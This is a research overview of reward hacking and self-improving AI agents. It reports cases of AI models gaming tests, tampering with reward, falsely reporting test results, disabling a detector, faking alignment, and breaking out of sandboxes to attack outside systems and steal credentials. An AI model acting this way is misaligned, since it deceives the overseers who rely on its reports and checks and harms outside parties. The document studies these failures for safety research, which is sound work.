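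Wang and colleagues describe two early experiments of this kind. Denison and colleagues trained assistants on a series of gameable tasks, starting with mild ones. Success on the mild tasks made the assistants more likely to exploit later ones, and they sometimes tampered with their own reward without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating, and the models then cheated in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in broader ways.

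A model trained on examples of cheating can learn to cheat in new ways without being much inclined to. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

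### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. They told models how to cheat on coding tests, through hints in the instructions or synthetic documents in the training data. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing tests in coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Afterwards, they tested the models in situations that had little to do with coding scores.

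Besides learning how to pass tests, the models showed drastic increases in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026). Some models also pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

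Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an AI judge's ratings of simulated conversations. The other two were how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague to expand its own role. As in the original study, misalignment rose as the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat, which suggests that cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase.

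Both studies also found that changing the instructions could largely prevent the wider misbehaviour. In this technique, called "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

A likely explanation is that models associate cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding it strengthens bad behaviour in general. If the instructions allow the exploit, the model is only doing as it was told. Rogero cautions that researchers still poorly understand why the method works. The method also doesn't fix the metric, and a program that exploits the tests is no more useful to its owner when the developer has allowed it.

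### Limits of giving permission

Inoculation prompting does not always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

They also tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. If the preparation had made no difference, its four runs would have had the four highest scores only once in 126 times. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how training that rewards cheating will change it.

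Misbehaviour can also persist in contexts that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were harmful. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness, as sentences that resembled the permission given in training could bring the misbehaviour back even if they meant the opposite.

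These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning. But the original Anthropic study found a related pattern in which, according to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

### A model trained to seek reward

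In August 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a larger experiment, training an Opus-sized model on 80 environments from the company's production training that they knew could be gamed. They named the model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible picture of what a real training run might produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent and detect cheating.

In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one case it did so after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, give dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack, which is strong evidence that the training caused the attacks.

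When the model misbehaved, its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or achieve a high score. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour reward-seeking, meaning that a model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek high scores for their own sake and models that seek them to protect some other goal. The two kinds could behave identically whenever a grader is present, so it matters that Hacker-Opus also behaved well without one.

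The absence of sabotage is encouraging after the 2025 results, but the models and training differed too much to say what caused the change. It is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because ordinary behavioural tests could miss other problems. One of the researchers noted that such tests gave very little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. Good behaviour without a grader is also only limited reassurance about a self-improvement loop, which always has a score.

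### What these cases say about ordinary training

The Anthropic researchers chose environments they knew to be gameable, so their experiments can't show how often ordinary training produces a model like Hacker-Opus. The experiments do show that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour in other situations. A developer who removed most of the gameable environments would give a model fewer chances to learn to cheat, but the harm might not fall in proportion.

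Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of dilution by mixing ordinary chat with examples of insecure code. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When instructions asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code was reduced to 20% of the mixture. Models trained with reinforcement learning on flawed scores may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume a small share of bad training data is harmless.

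Commercial models show signs of the same tendencies. OpenAI says that training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is not in itself cheating, but models also cheat without being asked to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the tests, counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases.

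The most serious cases were four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September 2026. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none of similar or worse severity.

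Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. The later assessment found two forms of misalignment. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In reruns, it continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems might be real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

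The models did not pursue goals beyond the exercise, coordinate with other agents or try to conceal what they had done. Hacker-Opus similarly did harm in pursuit of a result and showed no sign of wider goals. It misbehaved in every simulated version of the recent incidents, and its creators tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor.

The September assessment could not confirm that explanation. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of its reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, even though one would expect a rise if the environments directly rewarded such reasoning. The company identified no single root cause. The training analysis concentrated on biased reasoning, so reward hacking could still have encouraged the recklessness.

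In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30% of the time. Additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement, since it reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

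### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

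When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Most of this increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

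Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To separate the effect of approval from that of seeing the method, Vaid changed only the cheat's label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

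Approval therefore mattered, but the example probably did too, because it showed agents how to pass a test that no legitimate solution could pass. So even if a reviewer catches a cheat, leaving it where other agents can read it may help it spread.

The cheating partly carried over to new work. Vaid cleared the record and gave agents a second problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the carry-over depended on the conversation itself. Hacker-Opus is different because training had changed the model's parameters, which a new conversation would not undo.

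Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of cheats had risen from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread evidently depends on the task.

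Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 20% of agents cheated after a warning. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a company's own teams of agents.

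After seeing an accepted cheat, Luna cheated almost every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the version and the setting.

### How avoidable cheating is

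The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary work as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

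| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

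This range suggests that much of the cheating is avoidable with current methods. The models with the lowest rates are among the most capable, so a model can be highly capable without cheating often. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5. The tracker can't show why, but possible causes include better training environments, closer monitoring and more alignment training. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two comparisons in which they generally did, each with exceptions for one developer's models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

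Making tasks harder to exploit can greatly reduce cheating. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple changes of this kind cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. They did not reduce success on the tasks. Asking a model not to cheat seems less reliable. Rogero reproduces METR results in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

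But a low score on one test may not hold elsewhere. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which they may not have been able to solve honestly. Models can also behave differently in another field. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model, a predecessor of the one with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to block such activity. The tracker could itself become a target if developers start training models to do well on it, although Gray Swan keeps the test items private to make that harder.

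Even a cheating rate of 0.8% can matter when a search keeps only the best result. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent attempts at a task, with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, and cheating always scores higher than honest work. The search would select a cheating attempt whenever there was at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, the probability would be about 98%.

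## Case reports: systems that rewrite their own code to raise a score

In the simplest self-improvement loop, an AI agent proposes a change to its own code, a program runs the changed agent on a benchmark, and the loop keeps the change if the score rises. The next proposal builds on the changed agent. The language model inside usually stays the same, so the loop improves only the harness around it.

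The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Unlike the simplest loop, this one keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because they may lead to better ones later.

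Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the best agent's rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The code changes included finer tools for editing files and a step in which the agent makes several attempts and another model picks the best.

Luck can't explain a gain of 30 percentage points. If the true success rate of all 80 new agents had stayed at 20%, the luckiest would have scored about 33% on the 60 tasks given to working agents. The leading agents were tested on 200 tasks, which left less room for luck. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although Polyglot wasn't used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved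 19.0%. But a 50% score on SWE-bench doesn't mean that half of the problems have usable solutions, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

Zhang and colleagues based their design on the assumption that an agent with a higher score on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. One comparison supports this, since the gains soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes.

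The assumption that coding skill and self-modification skill rise together is weaker for deciding what to change than for making the change. Adding a tool to an agent is ordinary programming, but working out which tool would help takes a different kind of judgement. The follow-up paper *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten step to generate the instructions for each change. The machine's progress therefore depends on both skills rising together.

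### An agent that disabled its detector

In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues also gave the Darwin Gödel Machine 150 rounds to reduce these false reports.

The detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.

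One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had first improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting made-up tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing, although the underlying problem remained.

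A rule that kept the highest scorer would have chosen the second agent. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents in this run. They report that this kind of cheating happened more often when the functions were visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions evidently wasn't enough to prevent it, because the agent's own code still produced the log used for the check.

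### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report a mismatch between an agent's own benchmark score and its potential for further improvement, and question whether a high-scoring agent is the best one to build on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, for example, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet both were ancestors of the best agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, also describes an agent's own success rate as a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve.

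The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its three offspring solve 15 each, while agent B solves 20 and its three offspring solve 27 each. A has the higher individual score, 40% to B's 33%. The pooled rates are 29% for A's family and 42% for B's, so the system would usually build on B. It adds some randomness so that families with few results still get a chance.

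This corrects one weak proxy, but the pooled rate still consists of benchmark scores. If agents can exploit a flaw in the benchmark, pooling could make the problem worse. The descendants of the agent that removed the markers would probably inherit the change and score highly too, so the whole family would look promising.

### AIDE² and its hidden grades

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a system that separates the score an agent sees from the score that decides whether the loop keeps that agent. The researchers, who include the team behind SpecBench, work at Weco AI, which sells research agents of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

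AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code on a set of tasks, such as training a machine-learning model or solving a scheduling-style puzzle. It sees a public score after each attempt and submits one solution per task. A program scores these solutions on private data, and the average is the agent's grade. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the grade rises. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't raise the grade just by using more resources.

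In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores instead of private grades would have accepted them. Some of these may have been real improvements that got a low private grade by chance, but others had probably fitted the public data too closely.

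The research agents could not see the grade, but the outer loop read the grades of earlier versions before proposing the next one. The grade is therefore not a held-out evaluation of the whole process. Over 99 proposals, the outer loop could learn what scored well on the private data, and the system could also select versions that scored well by chance.

### How much of the rise could be luck

The top scorer among 100 equally good candidates will on average score 2.5 standard deviations above its true level. The same selection effect inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. If repeated gradings of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.03, selection alone would produce an apparent rise of 0.075, equal to the rise in the eight-day run. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, but they warn that noise from both loops adds up and that one lucky grade can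 misdirect the later search.

Chance can also produce the repeated acceptances that the paper treats as evidence of a sustained trend. If 100 equally good agents received random grades one after another, a new record would occur about 4.2 times on average after the first agent. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. The timing in the longest chain is somewhat more encouraging, since five of its seven acceptances came after step 20, when chance would produce only about 1.5. However, it is easy to find a pattern like this after the fact.

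A held-out evaluation is a better test, and Srikanth and colleagues ran one on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses long programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research codebases. On WeatherBench 2, the agent had to improve a physics-based weather model, a type of problem that was not among the selection tasks. The table gives each mean with its standard error.

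| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

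The final agent beat the original on all four, by between 2.6 and 7.4 standard errors. Luck in the grade used to select it can't have raised these results, so the loop did produce a better agent. The final agent was also clearly ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench were within the noise, and the weather result comes from three runs on a single task.

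Most of the improvement had also occurred by step 47. Between steps 47 and 85, the grade kept rising, but only ALE-Bench showed a clear further gain. The later acceptances may have been partly due to luck, or the agent may have become more specialised.

### What the accepted rewrites changed

Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its full history into every prompt. The final one switched between five drafting strategies and read short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Another addition was meant to keep the agent from picking solutions with one lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent picked.

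The most notable change affected the scoring of one task, where the private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent's code included a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the system repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it, and the repair seems legitimate. But it also means that the agent's code could affect the private scoring, as it could in the case of the missing markers. The patch may also have raised the grade, since the same solutions would now earn more points on that task.

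Reward hacking fell, although the loop had not selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues measured it with a graphics-chip test like the one in the SpecBench paper. They counted a program as reward hacking if it ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speed-up when used to train a whole model. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% at step 47, the same as the human-built agent's rate, and to 32% for the final agent.

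These rates come from 38 combinations of program and model, so reward hacking fell from about 21 cases to 12. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, but it could easily explain the three-case difference from the human-built agent. Under this definition, a program can count as reward hacking only if it shows a speed-up in isolation, so an agent that found fewer speed-ups would also appear to hack less. The researchers could not identify which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a reminder, added to every prompt that asks for code, that the model will be scored on private data.

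### Whether the improved agent improves agents better

In the eight-day run, Weco's human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites. The run therefore shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making further improvements. Such a gain would let progress accelerate, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's design assumes it occurs.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately. They took the agent from step 47 and tried to improve it further, using either that same agent or the human-built one to propose changes. Each proposer had three runs of 50 steps. Final grades averaged 0.780 when the self-improved agent proposed changes and 0.782 when the human-built one did. Runs with the self-improved agent approached their final level after about 20 steps, and runs with the human-built one after about 40. The researchers call the result inconclusive because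 three runs each are too few, and say that a firmer test would cost too much.

### Loops that also change the evaluator

The systems described so far all kept their benchmarks fixed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all work on self-improvement is of this kind, with an automatic score and people who check the outcome. They distinguish it from open-ended loops, which also change their own definition of "better" and have no fixed outside check.

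Scientific papers and mathematical proofs have no test suite, so a loop that produces them needs an evaluator. Agents can learn to satisfy a fixed evaluator, which is a practical reason to let it change. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, an AI writer produced papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although it had matched the real decisions on human-written papers only 78% of the time.

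The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the judge along with the agents but checks the judge against a fixed "anchor", a set of examples with known verdicts. The anchor uses real acceptance decisions for papers and human grades for proofs. The same judge scores all the agents throughout each period. At the end of the period, a new judge can take over only if it does better on the anchor. When a new judge takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

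Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system compares judges on the whole anchor, each replacement improves accuracy on it. The guarantee doesn't cover the new work that agents produce, which may differ from the anchor examples. To address this, they also rewarded new paper reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of a set of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. These similar rates would be fair if the two groups were equally good, but the experiment did not test whether they were. The reviewer's accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

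In the system's main results, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers by its AI writer, against 21.8% for a writer from the fixed-evaluator search, which used similar resources. All four preferred the system's writer, but their individual acceptance rates for its papers were 2%, 29%, 43% and 81%. This disagreement makes it hard to say how good the papers were, and no people judged them.

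In mathematics, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed one. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the system's prover and helped to select it. Without that grader, the lead disappeared, with the system's prover at 4.03 and the human-designed one at 4.08.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the new system passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the fixed-evaluator search passed 21 (75.0%). The evolving code reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to that lead. Seven of the eight reviewers used during the search accepted at least 80% of the failing code they saw, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these seven gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer was much stricter, but it took over after the system had produced its best coder. The reviewer may have affected the result in other ways, since most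 code changes in the run affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared.

### Evaluator preference collapse

A system that improves itself without an external check may simply learn to match its judge's preferences. Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, studied an agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as "step by step". In each round, GPT-4o compared an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written step by step. A win made the agent more likely to use that strategy again, and a loss made it less likely.

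After 16 rounds, "step by step" had 48.4% of the total weight. Liu measured concentration as the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which is 0 when all strategies have equal weight. Concentration was 1.464 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.716 with a judge that flipped a coin, and 0.251 when a check for correct answers replaced the judge wherever possible. This suggests that the agent was learning which strategies GPT-4o favored rather than which ones worked.

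The evidence is weak, however. The main result comes from one short run, and the procedure favours "step by step". When the agent picks that strategy, the judge compares two answers of the same kind, and a win adds 8% to the strategy's weight while a loss removes only 4%. The published numbers also don't match the procedure. A strategy that started with an equal share and won all 16 rounds would finish with about 26% of the weight, not the published 48.4%.

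Liu's follow-up experiments gave unstable results. They measured how far strategies learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 0.5 or more is substantial. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an average of 1.18 over eight runs in May. An identical set in June gave exactly zero in every run, and further runs on 27 June again showed a strong effect.

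Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update of GPT-4o. A technical fault seems at least as likely. The agent picks strategies at random and every verdict changes a weight, so exactly zero in all eight runs is the expected result if the judge returned no usable verdicts. The recommendation to record the judge's version and repeat measurements every month is still sensible, because the company that supplies the judge can change it at any time.

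### What single runs can show

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen again. The agent that removed the markers shows that a self-improvement loop can reward disabling a detector, and the outside benchmarks show that AIDE² produced at least one better agent. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from only one of their three complete runs on those benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the runs with two and four acceptances produced similar gains.

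Single runs are especially weak evidence for comparing methods, because one lucky early change can shape the rest of the run. Iacob and colleagues ran one main search per method for programming, papers and proofs. Their margins of error cover variation among the test papers or problems, but not variation between repeated searches.

The researchers did repeat one experiment, in which agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on walking, and the researchers then tested them on jumping. All five searches that gradually made the walking task harder led to robots that could jump, compared with three of the five that kept the task fixed. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of the changing task would occur about 22% of the time.

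## Case reports: automated AI researchers working to a single score

Agents that rewrite themselves change only their own harness, but developers also use agents to do research on other models. People choose the problem and the score, and the agents propose methods, run experiments and build on whatever scores well. In April 2026, Anthropic published such an experiment on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

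### Recovering a performance gap

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies was better.

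The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours in total), at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, and could read the others' findings.

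The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular data.

### Results on other data and a production model

Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers applied the two leading methods to mathematics and coding, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They could retune the methods' settings but not change how the methods worked. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, and these were much weaker for code.

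The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of extracting the model's own preferences between replies gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production, a strong conclusion to draw from one trial. Anthropic's two accounts also differ on which method the trial tested. The summary says it was the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a method with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

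### Entries that gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next model.

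Agents used another trick to extract the hidden labels. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. A higher score meant the new answer was right, and a lower score meant the old one was. With 1,000 test examples and a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, each change would move the PGR by 0.005, and about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

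Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, though neither account describes the procedure. Test scores alone could not have exposed them, because shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data. The methods were more revealing, since a program that runs code to see whether it works has not learned from a weak teacher, whatever its score. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and found them much quicker to check than to invent. They expect that to change if agents optimise only for results.

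### Ten alignment failures

The follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one failure in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger one.

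For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They took the geometric mean of these results over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. A method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero.

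Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Selected methods still produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

A separate check used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The selected methods improved this rating in almost every comparison, but sometimes by much less than the benchmarks suggested. On deception, the winning method closed about 82% of the benchmark gap, but its Petri rating improved only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to 1. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the rating improved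 from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way. The auditor and judge were both Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the agents.

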